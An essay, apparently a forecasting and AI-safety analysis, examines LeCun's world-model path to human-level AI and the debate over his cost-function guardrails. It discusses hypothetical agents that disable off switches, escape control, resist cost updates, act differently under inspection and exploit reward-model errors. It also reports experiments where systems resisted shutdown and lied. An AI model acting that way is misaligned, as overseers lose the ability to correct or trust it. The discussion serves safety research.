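In a survey published in March 2025 by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This suggests that the possibility that current approaches won't be enough deserves attention. The share might be lower today, because the survey came before most of the recent progress in mathematics and long software tasks. Respondents may also have interpreted "scaling up current approaches" differently, with some thinking of larger text models and others including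 reinforcement learning and tools.

The scenario sets can still be useful to someone who takes LeCun seriously. The "Progress stalls" scenario describes how an off-ramp would look from the outside for the first few years. Later developments could vary widely, and the next four subsections describe four possible paths.

### A stall, then a slow replacement

In the scenario closest to LeCun's forecasts, LLMs stop improving at tasks that are physical or hard to score. Companies find that more training is no longer worth the money, and researchers turn to world models, which need several more ideas before they work well.

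LeCun expects this to take a long time because several abilities are missing, including persistent memory and planning at several levels. He told Fridman that researchers would also have to get these abilities to work together, and would probably run into problems that nobody has noticed yet.

A list like this pushes the date back because every ability on it must be ready. Suppose each of four abilities has an 80% chance of being ready by 2036. If progress on each is independent, the chance that all four are ready is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Progress may not be independent, because one good method for learning representations could also help with planning and memory. If the four succeed or fail together, the chance is 80%.

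A lack of funding could add to the delay. According to Quartz, world models were still a secondary bet for investors in early 2026, when the largest investments were going to LLM companies. If LLMs stalled, investors might move their money to world models, but they might also lose interest in AI altogether.

Hardware could delay widespread use even after the first success. LeCun estimated in 2024 that matching the brain's computing power would take 100,000 to a million graphics processors, each using half a kilowatt to a kilowatt. That is at least 50 megawatts, compared with 25 watts for a brain. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, and a single high-end chip can now perform that many. If he is right, hardware would not cause a delay.

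The world-model route would give governments the most warning. LeCun expects machines with a cat's or a parrot's abilities first, followed by gradual improvement. The main evidence against this route is that its first step, a stall in LLM progress, hasn't happened. The time horizons METR measures for AI models were still growing rapidly in November 2026.

### A stall, then a sudden arrival

LLMs might stall shortly before someone finds a world-model design that improves rapidly with scale. The data centres, engineers and video collections would already be available, so a company could scale up the new model much faster than OpenAI scaled up its early language models.

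Based on the estimated cost of training V-JEPA 2, a run 10,000 times as large would cost about $1.2 billion. OpenAI took four years to scale up by roughly the same factor, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A rich company with the chips already installed could probably do it in one or two years, if it had a design that justified the expense.

LeCun rejects this path. He told Fridman that human-level AI is "not going to be an event", and he thinks the idea that someone will discover a secret and switch on a machine comes from science fiction. He argues that any breakthrough will spread quickly, as happened when other researchers reproduced AlphaGo within three months. That is a good reason to doubt that one company would stay far ahead, but progress could still be fast, because many companies could improve the method at the same time.

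LeCun's own account of deep learning also fits a sudden arrival better than he suggests. In his conversation with Manyika, he recalled that within 18 months of the first papers on neural networks for speech recognition, practically every phone's speech recogniser used one. The underlying research had taken decades, so people who watched only the products would have seen very little progress before a sudden, large improvement.

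The experiments so far show little sign of such a jump. Adding levels to H-JEPA soon stopped helping, partly because some recordings were too short to train the added levels. A company can't solve a shortage of recordings just by renting more chips. World models could plausibly improve very fast after a breakthrough, but going from today's robot arms to human level in a year or two would require several problems to be solved at the same time.

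### The two routes merge

Progress may never stall, because developers can add world models to LLM systems as soon as world models become useful. An LLM could interpret a request and divide it into steps, and a world model could compare possible movements for each step. The combined system would improve gradually, with no identifiable year in which one route replaced the other.

LeCun expects LLMs to keep a role in such a system. In Geneva in July 2025, he said that they are extremely good at turning thoughts into language, but that the thinking would have to happen elsewhere. He told Gamble that language would be an interface "to a system that thinks". LLM developers would probably describe the same system as an LLM with a physics tool.

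A merger requires the fewest unexpected developments of the four paths. Some recent work, including Genie 4 and Garrido's proposal at AMI Labs, already points toward one.

The need for world models would delay human-level AI the least if LLM systems mainly lack physical skill. A world model would then only have to supply that skill, and wouldn't have to learn mathematics, law and programming from video. The trend in LLM performance would remain a reasonable guide to progress in office work, but forecasters would need separate evidence about robots.

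### LLM agents make world models work

LLMs could also produce the technology that reaches human level even if they fall short of it themselves. LLM agents would write and debug the code for world-model experiments, run the experiments, analyse the results and try again, so world-model laboratories would complete more experiments each month. The agents might later propose better designs, and one of those designs could reach human level without containing a language model.

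If LLMs do the research that leads to human-level AI, the industry's investment in them will have made it arrive sooner. That would undercut the off-ramp claim even if LeCun were right about what LLMs can do alone. LLM progress would also remain relevant to forecasts, because better LLM agents would speed up the development of world models.

World-model research is well suited to such agents, at least on a small scale. A model as small as LeWorldModel trains quickly on one graphics card, and success in a simulated task is easy to score. If a run takes four hours, 100 cards can test 600 variants a day. METR finds that models do best on this kind of work, where a computer can check the answer.

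The evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes mainly from LLM companies. The most important example is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. If world models would otherwise take ten years, the same doubling in world-model research would cut that to five, or to between about three and eight across METR's plausible range. That is probably too optimistic, because the estimate includes some acceleration from other causes and because robot experiments take longer than software experiments.

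The parts of a project that agents can't speed up limit how much time they can save. Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of programming and analysis and four years of waiting for large training runs and robot trials. If agents make the programming and analysis five times as fast, the project takes 6/5 + 4 = 5.2 years. Even infinitely fast agents would only reduce it to four years. To shorten it further, they would have to choose better experiments so that the laboratory needed fewer of them.

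The main uncertainty is whether agents can choose well, because models did poorly when METR had them design evaluations. LeCun thinks machines will work for a long time like "a staff of diligent research assistants", with scientists deciding what to study, and that human-level AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. But his description is compatible with a large speed-up. He compares scientists and machines to professors and doctoral students, and says that students sometimes come up with ideas their professors hadn't thought of. A laboratory with 10,000 diligent assistants would test far more of its professors' ideas, so it would be more likely to test one that leads to a breakthrough.

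He also told Manyika that a problem this hard needs the whole scientific community, because nobody has all the good ideas. LLM agents that read every published paper and reproduce its code would make that community larger.

### Does the physical world set a speed limit?

An LLM agent can run a program thousands of times in an hour, but a robot practising pouring tea has to wait for each pour to finish. Silver and Sutton point out that learning from physical experience can go only as fast as actions are carried out and their consequences appear, and they think this may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. Their example is a new drug, which needs trials in patients however well an AI designs it.

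Collecting data would delay progress less than learning that must happen in sequence, because a developer can run many robots at once. Ten robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 25 years to collect 500,000 hours of data, while 1,000 robots would take three months. The developer could therefore finish sooner, but at a much higher cost.

Money helps less when each trial depends on the result of the last. If a developer needs 50 rounds of testing and redesign, and each round takes a month, the work takes more than four years, however many robots the developer has. Some of the applications LeCun mentioned to Gamble have much slower feedback. A model that plans diabetes treatment can learn within hours how a dose affects blood sugar, but may need years to learn how the plan affects a patient's eyes and kidneys.

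World models are partly an attempt to get around this limit. Gamble argues that objects fall and liquids flow the same way whatever machine handles them, so a model can learn how they move from video and then needs only some calibration for a particular robot. V-JEPA 2-AC, which needed little robot data, supports this for simple arm movements.

Practice inside a learned simulation helps too, mainly because developers can run many copies of the simulation at once. Dreamer 4's simulation runs barely faster than Minecraft itself, but 1,000 graphics processors could give an agent about 1,000 years of practice in one year. However, Quartz notes that accurate simulations are expensive to build and that skills learned in them may not transfer to the physical world. Developers still need real trials to find out where the simulation is wrong.

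The need for physical interaction will probably slow progress in robotics and medicine more than it slows the invention of better world models. Researchers can develop a new architecture using video and simulated tasks, then spend longer making it dependable on physical machines. Forecasters should specify whether they are predicting the invention or its dependable use, because the two could be years apart.

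### Putting the routes into one forecast

A forecaster who is unsure about LeCun's claim doesn't have to pick a side. The chance of human-level AI by a given date is:

P(arrival) = P(L) × P(arrival | L) + (1 − P(L)) × P(arrival | not L)

Here L means that the LLM route is sufficient. P(arrival | L) is the chance of arrival by the date if it is, and P(arrival | not L) is the chance if it isn't. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the LLM route suffices, a 50% chance of arrival by the date if so, and a 10% chance otherwise. The total is:

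0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.35 + 0.03 = 38%

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey or a model. The next table keeps the 50% and varies the other two.

| Chance that the LLM route suffices | Total if arrival otherwise has a 10% chance | 30% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| 70% | 38% | 44% | 47% |
| 30% | 22% | 36% | 43% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% | 41% |

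The argument over LLMs matters much more in the first column of totals than in the last. A forecaster whose confidence in the LLM route drops from 90% to 10% should cut the total from 46% to 14% in the first column, but only from 49% to 41% in the last. A sudden breakthrough, or LLM agents that speed up world-model research, would move a forecaster towards the last column. Anyone who uses LeCun's argument to justify long timelines therefore has to argue both that LLMs will fall short and that the alternative will be slow.

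The forecaster also has to decide whether an LLM with a built-in world model counts as the LLM route or as LeCun's. P(L) should be higher if it counts as the LLM route. Either choice works if applied consistently, but counting it under both routes would inflate the total.

Under the same numbers, a missed date would be fairly weak evidence for LeCun's view. The chance that the date passes without human-level AI is 62%, made up of 35 points in which the LLM route suffices but needs more time and 27 in which it doesn't suffice. If that happens, the probability that the LLM route suffices falls from 70% to 35/62, or about 56%.

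### Signs to watch

The four paths look similar at first, because companies on all of them keep selling LLMs while small teams improve world models. These observations would help to tell them apart:

| Observation | Path it favours |
|---|---|
| LLM time horizons barely grow for a year despite larger training runs, and each new physical skill needs its own breakthrough | Slow replacement |
| LLMs stall in the same way, but planners on real robots improve steeply every time developers enlarge the model | Sudden arrival |
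| The best robots get much worse if engineers remove either the LLM or the world model | Merger |
| World-model laboratories report that LLM agents found the main idea behind an advance, as well as writing the code | LLM agents do the research |

It is quite possible that the two routes will combine. For example, LLM agents might find the design that makes a merged system work. Even so, a forecaster who saw LLMs stall without any improvement in planners would have good reason to expect a longer wait for advanced AI.

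The last sign is the hardest to see from outside. Companies may not disclose how much of their research AI does, and a paper's author list won't show whether an agent suggested the key experiment. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example of how to find out. Similar access to AMI Labs or Embo would let evaluators measure whether LLMs are speeding up work on world models, which LeCun expects to replace LLMs.

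## LeCun's guardrail proposal and the dispute over what to put in it

LeCun expects world-model agents to be safer and more capable than LLMs. He proposes an agent that can act only by minimising cost functions its designers have written, including safety guardrails. His critics mostly accept that such an agent would minimise those functions, but doubt that anyone knows which ones to write. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who wrote the most detailed critique, argues that LeCun's own suggestions would give the agent reasons to escape human control. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun, would rather start with predictors that have no goals.

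### An agent in six modules

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) divides an agent into six modules. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the robot that carries a full cup across a room.

| Module | Job | In the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the current task | Makes "cup on the table" the goal |
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | Locates the cup, the furniture and any people |
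| World model | Predicts the states that possible actions would lead to | Predicts what happens on each route |
| Cost | Turns a state into one number, where lower is better | Penalises spills and collisions |
| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest total cost | Picks a route and makes the first movement |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Records that a tight turn led to a spill |

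The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed, and LeCun compares it to pain and hunger. The critic is a trained network that predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow later. Each part is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Here s is a state, the ICᵢ are the intrinsic terms, the TCⱼ are the critic's terms, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. To score a plan, the agent sums C(s) over the states the world model predicts.

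The critic is needed because the planner can predict only a limited time ahead. Suppose the robot's battery is at 15% and the charger is two rooms away. Nothing is wrong yet, so the intrinsic cost is low. But the memory contains earlier occasions when a battery at 15% ran out ten minutes later, and an empty battery has a high intrinsic cost. Training adjusts the critic to predict the later cost from the earlier state, and the planner can then treat a low battery as bad in itself.

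LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost include force overloads, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. He adds curiosity, and social drives such as seeking human company, enjoying praise and finding people's pain unpleasant, which he likens to empathy. In slides for a 2023 talk at MIT, he wrote that objective-driven systems "will be made subservient to humans", but he gave no formula for subservience. He argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour as it learns.

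### What minimising a cost guarantees

LLM developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that the training didn't cover. At Harvard, LeCun described his alternative as safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), he told researchers in Montreal in February that guardrails enforced while an agent is planning can't be circumvented, and called this "safe by construction". He had a similar idea years earlier in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, where he wanted to hardwire rules into machines, like the oath doctors take.

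The design guarantees that the agent carries out the plan with the lowest predicted total cost, guardrails included, of those its planner found. A cleverly worded request cannot switch off this comparison between plans if the code always runs it.

LeCun somewhat exaggerates the contrast with LLMs. Companies also run separate classifiers that check an LLM's inputs and outputs, and these don't depend on the model refusing. A guardrail cost differs mainly in that it checks the predicted consequences of an action rather than a piece of text.

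His own paper also describes ways for an agent to act without the guarantee. Planning is slow, so LeCun gives the agent a second mode in which a policy chooses actions without using the world model or the cost. The agent learns this policy by imitating its own earlier plans. Like an LLM that has learned to refuse, a policy that has learned to imitate safe plans may do something else in an unfamiliar situation. Designers could fix much of this by having the world model and guardrails check every action the policy proposes, which takes one prediction per action rather than the thousands needed for a full search.

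The configurator is another weak point because it can change the weights of the intrinsic terms, though not the terms themselves, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments could make the basic drives, including the guardrails, hard to control. The obvious remedy is to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights. LeCun also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design, because he does not know how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

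In the chatbot version on the MIT slides, a planner searches for a representation of a good answer, with guardrail objectives for things like factuality and toxicity. An LLM then turns the representation into text. LeCun writes that this removes the need for training with human feedback. But the guardrails check only the representation, so the guarantee doesn't cover the text, and the LLM could still word the answer badly or add something false.

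### A person beside the shortest route

In the original cup example, the robot went through the middle of the room because that route had the lowest goal cost. Now suppose someone is standing there and the designers have added a guardrail cost of 10 for passing close to a person while carrying a hot drink.

| Route | Goal cost | Guardrail cost | Total | Total if the goal counts four times as much |
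|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the middle of the room | 2 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Around the sofa | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Behind the bookcase | 9 | 0 | 9 | 36 |

The robot now correctly goes around the sofa, even though it spills half the drink. The guardrail has to apply to every predicted state along the route, as it does in LeCun's slides. A guardrail on the final state alone would not protect the person, because by then the robot is already at the table.

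The last column shows how a penalty can fail. If the owner is in a hurry and the configurator multiplies the goal cost by four, the middle route again has the lowest total cost, at 18 against 20. With a weight of w on the goal, the robot takes the middle route past the person whenever 2w + 10 is less than 5w, which means w is above about 3.3. Any finite penalty can be outweighed in this way if the goal can become valuable enough.

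A hard constraint has no such point. The planner rejects every route that passes too close to a person, then picks the lowest-cost route from the rest, so the robot goes around the sofa however urgent the drink is. LeCun's writing supports both readings. The formula in his 2022 paper adds up weighted costs, which makes guardrails penalties, but he has since written that the system "must abide by the safety guardrail constraints". Only a hard constraint justifies the word "must". Hard constraints are also practical, since engineers already impose them on temperature and pressure in model-predictive control of chemical plants.

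Hard constraints also have problems. If people are standing on every route, the robot has no permitted plan, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do. It can't always just stop, because stopping is fine in a living room but not halfway across a road.

Uncertainty about people's movements creates a further problem. Suppose the person is sitting well clear of the middle route, but there is a 5% chance that they stand up and step into it. LeCun's slides allow for planning on the average case or the worst case. The middle route has an average cost of 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5, so the robot takes it if it plans on the average. If it plans for the worst case, the cost rises to 12 and it goes around the sofa. But somebody could also come round the sofa, and a robot that rules out every possible collision will never move in a busy house. The designers therefore have to choose an acceptable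 probability of harm, whatever architecture they use.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

The example assumes that the designers know what to penalise. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that for a very capable agent they don't. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such an agent would work, and thinks the design could lead to safe AI if somebody works out what to put in the intrinsic cost.

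His critique begins with the drives LeCun lists. An agent whose cost rises when its battery is low has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. It could persuade people to charge it, or arrange to charge itself without asking. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to stop people from hurting it, and a curious agent has a reason to stop them from keeping it somewhere dull. In each case, more control over its surroundings lowers the agent's expected cost. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same means are useful for very different goals.

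LeCun answered a version of this argument in 2019, in a Facebook discussion reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied that a robot could resist being switched off without such a drive. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, and a person might switch it off, its best plan includes preventing the person from doing so.

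Suppose the robot's cost function assigns 100 to a failed delivery, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. The off switch then adds 1 to the expected cost of every plan that leaves it working. The planner will disable the switch if doing so adds less than 1, even though nobody programmed the robot to preserve itself.

LeCun replied that self-preservation disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that only a fool would leave out a safeguard term. In this example, a guardrail penalty of 10 for touching the switch is enough to make the robot leave it alone, unless the penalty for a failed delivery exceeds 1,000. A hard constraint would work however large the delivery penalty was, provided the designers had thought of every way to disable the switch, including persuading the robot's owner not to use it.

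LeCun's other reply works for the coffee example but not for the drives in his 2022 paper, because a battery always runs down again and curiosity has no natural end. The paper's agent minimises its intrinsic cost "over the long run". According to a magazine article LeCun quoted in the debate, he had also told the BBC that robots would not be built with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. His 2022 paper, published five years after that article, lists hunger as one of the drives.

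The designers could remove the three drives. Byrnes doubts this would solve the problem, since the agent may need curiosity to learn. An ordinary goal, like designing a better solar cell, would also give it similar reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

This part of the critique is sound, but it applies only to an agent that can predict how people will behave and plan far enough ahead to act on those predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC compared single arm movements, so it could not have found a plan to protect its power supply. A household robot that plans a few minutes ahead, with a model that covers only furniture and cups, would be similarly limited. But LeCun wants an agent that can plan a trip from New York to Paris, which would require a model that predicts what other people are likely to do.

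LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are weaker than hardwired drives, and pointed out that orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, don't try to dominate. That may be true of apes, but in a planner, a subgoal's strength is the amount by which it lowers the expected cost. In the coffee example this amount was 1, and it would be 100 if the failed delivery had a cost of 10,000.

### Writing down care for people

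Drives that made the agent care about people might outweigh its dangerous ones, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write them. LeCun offers only a few phrases, such as feeling good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", but the designers need code that takes in a state and produces a number. Human brains contain something that does this job, which suggests it is possible. However, researchers don't know how it works, and Byrnes notes that it may depend on growing up with a human body among other people.

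He also rejects the idea that kind treatment would make up for a missing drive. Sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, he writes, but being nice to them does not reliably make them nice. They may cooperate to gain someone's trust and stop when cooperating no longer benefits them.

How much this matters depends on the agent's job. The cup robot doesn't need to care about anyone if it keeps its distance, moves slowly and limits the force of its grip. Engineers can measure all of these, and industrial robots already have such limits. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* similarly describes the intrinsic cost as covering damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints on its behaviour. An agent that runs a company could do great harm while staying within every limit on speed and force. Its designers would need costs for fraud, manipulation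 and unsafe products, and no sensor measures those. Byrnes is right about that agent, but his argument doesn't show that LeCun's guardrails would fail on the cup robot.

LeCun answers that society already designs objectives for people and companies. On his MIT slides, he writes that doing this for human and superhuman entities is "called law making". In the Facebook debate, he added that machines should be easier to govern than people because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and education can only shape a person's behaviour from outside.

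The comparison with law helps LeCun's critics as much as it helps him, because laws are full of gaps that companies with good lawyers find. Courts can deal with a new kind of fraud by considering what a law was for, but a planner compares numbers, and nothing in that comparison makes it follow the purpose behind them.

### A planner that searches for the score's mistakes

If designers can't write a formula for human happiness, they could train a network to recognise it. LeCun doesn't specify this method, so Byrnes reconstructs what he might have in mind:

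1. The robot records video while it does various things.
2. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether somebody nearby is joyful, is praising the robot or is in pain.
3. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the other four.
4. The designers freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, while they thank it for not turning off the drip. The agent has company, praise and happy people around it, and nobody is in pain, so it gets full marks on every question. The network makes no mistake in this example, so the fault lies in the questions themselves.

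The network will also make mistakes, because it has to rate situations unlike anything in its training data. The critic has the same problem when it estimates the future cost of plans the agent has never tried. Ordinary machine-learning systems also face this problem, but a planner makes it worse by searching for whatever gets the best score. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own films and discovers a strange texture that the network rates higher than any real person's happiness.

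Suppose a planner scores 8,000 plans that are equally good for people, and the errors in its scores follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The planner will overestimate the plan with the best score by about 3.8 points on average. With errors like these, a longer search makes the overestimate only slightly larger. But neural networks can also make rare, enormous errors, and a longer search is more likely to find one.

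This step has the most experimental support. Dreamer 4's imaginary pickaxes came from a policy trained against a learned model, a method closely related to planning. At the Montreal workshop, Shuran Song, a robotics researcher, described training a robot policy in generated video with separate rewards for picking up, lifting and placing an object. The policy got stuck at picking up and kept collecting that reward. These failures were harmless and easy to spot. Byrnes's more worrying claim, that a capable agent would protect such a trick from people who tried to stop it, depends on his argument about control.

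In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that if an AI became too clever for people to set its objectives, another AI could set them. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, the part that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Bengio, who helped invent those networks, answered that discriminators and critics tend to be biased. A generator trained against a discriminator that no longer learns ends up producing one kind of image that happens to score well. A frozen happiness score would have the same weakness.

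Designers could add a penalty for unfamiliar situations, so that the planner stays where its scores are reliable. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the simplest versions to severely limit an agent meant to invent things. The trade-off looks acceptable for a household robot but much less so for an AI scientist. LeCun acknowledges the difficulty, since he listed preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space among the "problems to solve" on his MIT slides.

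### Aircraft and corrections

LeCun's broader answer is that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft. He pointed out in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him admitting that the work won't be easy but saying it is "extremely premature" to call the problem unsolvable. According to Digital Watch, he made the same comparison in Geneva in 2025 and included regulation as well as engineering. On the MIT slides, he proposes solving alignment by trial and error in sandboxed systems.

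This is a reasonable description of how most technologies became safe, and the same method would work for most mistakes in a robot's cost function. If the cup robot brushes past people, its owner complains and the manufacturer raises the penalty. But the method works only if people notice failures and can recover from them. An agent that can predict the effects of an inspection might behave differently during one, unlike an aircraft with a weak wing.

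LeCun and Russell's debate over Facebook illustrates the difference. LeCun gave the company as an example of successful correction, because it had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell used the same history to support his own point, because a company full of experts had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right, since Facebook had made a mistake and was able to correct it. It could do so because the recommendation system had no model of the company's plans to change it, and so could not act to prevent the change.

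LeCun's 2022 design also conflicts with his 2019 reply to Russell, where he said competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen behaviour appears. In 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must not be subject to learning "nor to external modifications". He could resolve this by locking the cost against everyone except the manufacturer. But an agent that plans to minimise its present cost has a reason to avoid the manufacturer's next update, so it would need a guardrail against doing so.

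As a last line of defence, LeCun proposes a specialised machine that polices the others. He thinks it would always beat a general-purpose machine with similar computing power. Bengio, summarising the debate, inferred from Russell's remarks that the policing machine would be armed and could also have the wrong objectives. He suspected that the real disagreement was over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to accept a 0.1% chance of failure if failure meant the end of humanity.

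Byrnes argues that researchers should work out how to make an AI care about people before they build it, as they would have to if they were engineering a new intelligent species. Otherwise they could publish a recipe for powerful AI without one for making it safe. LeCun used to reply that without a semi-credible design, the discussion was like arguing about the sex of angels. That reply has weakened as his designs have improved. V-JEPA 2-AC plans the movements of real robots, and its only objective is to minimise the distance to a goal image.

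### Reading the plan, and changing the design

A separate analysis, *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, is more optimistic about the architecture. Because the agent plans explicitly, people could check its plan for catastrophic states before it acts. With a policy network, they could only try to explain a reaction afterwards. The analysis leaves open whether the modules would keep their separate functions. If engineers trained them all together, the world model's predictions might become biased towards certain actions.

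Byrnes commented that understanding such an agent looks extraordinarily hard, but even harder with other approaches. People need another model to read a JEPA's predicted states. The analysis therefore relies heavily on testing and on whoever deploys the agent, who decides how much power it has and how far ahead it may plan. It also uses a rule of thumb from computing that each extra nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten. Going from 99% to 99.99% would therefore cost 100 times as much, and a company in a hurry might not pay that.

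In the comments on Byrnes's post, Peter McCluskey suggested modifying the design by training a model on text and video and using it to estimate how a typical person would feel. Byrnes answered that this is a good way to train the happiness score but doesn't solve the hard part, because the planner would still search for the score's errors.

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of the post, went further and argued that a modified version of LeCun's agent might be possible to align. He proposed separate networks that translate the agent's internal states into text, and a module he called an altruism controller. He also wanted the world model's higher levels to learn very slowly, perhaps changing little over any five-year period, so that the guardrails and people's understanding of the agent could keep up.

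The slow learning addresses a gap in LeCun's paper. A fixed guardrail takes in the agent's representation of the world, and that representation changes as the agent learns. If the numbers that used to represent "person nearby" come to represent something else, the guardrail will stop working. But an agent whose understanding barely changes in five years would be a poor researcher, and its developer's competitors would probably not wait. Leventov later suggested training the agent on the outputs of a well-behaved LLM, which would make the agent's safety depend on the technology LeCun considers intrinsically unsafe.

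### LeCun and Bengio in February 2026

Bengio proposes building an AI without goals, which avoids the question of which goals to give it. He calls it Scientist AI, and founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. It would explain and predict the world without preferring any outcome. Bengio compares it to the laws of physics, which hold whether or not anyone gets hurt. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" he could build AI without hidden goals.

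Bengio and LeCun presented their ideas at the Montreal workshop on 5 February. Later that month, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Bengio reported that AI systems in controlled experiments had resisted being shut down, lied to achieve their goals and behaved differently during tests, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He argued that telling such systems to be helpful and harmless was not enough.

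LeCun responded in a post, reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), that he disagreed "with the whole premise", arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", but said this is because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He called his recommendation "the exact opposite of Yoshua's". He argued that AI systems should have goals and be designed so that "they can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we ...", within the guardrails.

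The claim that everything useful has an objective is true of agents but not of predictors. A weather forecasting program is useful, and although its developers trained or tuned it with the objective of matching past weather, it has no objective about what the weather should be. LeCun's own architecture contains such a predictor, the world model. In the cup robot, the world model has no goal, and the robot moves only because the cost and the actor are attached to it.

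Bengio doesn't want to do without agents forever. He told the workshop that a predictor without goals could be a safe building block for them. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he proposed using such predictors to monitor other AI agents and act as their guardrails. LeCun's post describes only the first stage of this plan, the predictor without goals.

LeCun and Bengio disagree more deeply about why LLMs are unsafe. LeCun blames their lack of objectives, while Bengio blames objectives that nobody chose, which models pick up from human text and from training with human feedback. The experiments Bengio cited in Delhi don't clearly favour either explanation. A model that resists being replaced might be pursuing a goal, or it might be imitating the many people and fictional robots in its training data who do the same. LeCun's explanation is harder to defend for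 the LLM agents of late 2026, because developers now train them with reinforcement learning to complete long tasks.

### How a predictor could avoid having goals

According to the workshop notes, Bengio would keep goals out of the model by rewriting its training data as statements about who said what. Training an ordinary LLM on "the earth is flat" makes it slightly more likely to write that sentence. Bengio would change the sentence to "somebody wrote that the earth is flat", which is true. The model then has to estimate separately whether the earth is flat, and explain why a person might say so.

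The training would reward the model only for matching past observations, never for the consequences of its predictions, which rules out reinforcement learning. For example, a model's forecast that a bank will collapse could cause a panic that makes the forecast come true, but the model would not be rewarded for that.

Bengio also argues that a predictor is extremely unlikely to become an agent by accident, because achieving a goal in the world would require it to get many separate outputs right. If each of 100 moves in a game of Go has a 1% chance of being right by luck, the chance of getting them all right is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. This calculation only rules out agency that arises by chance. A training process could still favour agency, so the predictor's safety depends on the rules for training.

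People could also turn a safe predictor into an agent without retraining it. A model that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when somebody plays the moves it rates highest. Bengio's plan allows for this, since he wants people to decide when to add agency and how much, but a goal-free predictor is no safer than a planner if careless people use it.

### What they agree on, and a possible combination

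Besides agreeing about LLMs, LeCun and Bengio both think fine-tuning is too weak as a safety measure, and both want a model of the world that is separate from any goals. On the workshop's panel, they both defended planning against a colleague who thought trained policies might generalise just as well. Each argued that a model of the world is much simpler than a rule that gives the right action for every situation.

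LeCun's and Bengio's proposals could also be combined. LeCun's agent needs a guardrail that recognises harm, and Bengio's predictor estimates how likely a given action is to cause harm. The cup robot could use the predictor to estimate the probability that its route would scald somebody, and drop the route if that probability was above, say, 0.1%. This would be a hard constraint with an explicit tolerance. It would also cover harms that are easier to describe in words than in a formula, such as misleading a customer.

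The combination would not fully escape Byrnes's critique, because the planner would now search for plans that the predictor wrongly considers safe. Bengio's answer is that the predictor should be cautious about whatever it doesn't know. He argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, although it may withhold some of what it knows. A strange plan should therefore get an uncertain answer, and the robot would not carry it out. That holds for an ideal predictor, which weighs every explanation of the data correctly. LawZero would have to train a network that approximates the ideal, and the planner would search for cases where the network is confident but wrong.

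## Whether guardrails hold when the world model is wrong

The guardrails in LeCun's design check what the world model predicts, which may differ from what happens. If the model wrongly predicts a clear path, a robot can hit someone even though its plan passed every check. In simulated tests, guardrails have prevented many accidents but not all, and longer searches have sometimes led to worse plans. The most promising results come from a separate safety check that allows for errors in the predictions.

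### A person in the wrong place

A robot with guardrails can still cause harm for three reasons. Its designers may have left a hazard out of the cost function, which is Byrnes's main worry. The world model may make a wrong prediction, so the cost function covers the hazard but the cost is never applied. Or the prediction may be right but not affect the decision, for instance because a trained policy chose the action without using the model. Adding more cost terms helps only with the first problem.

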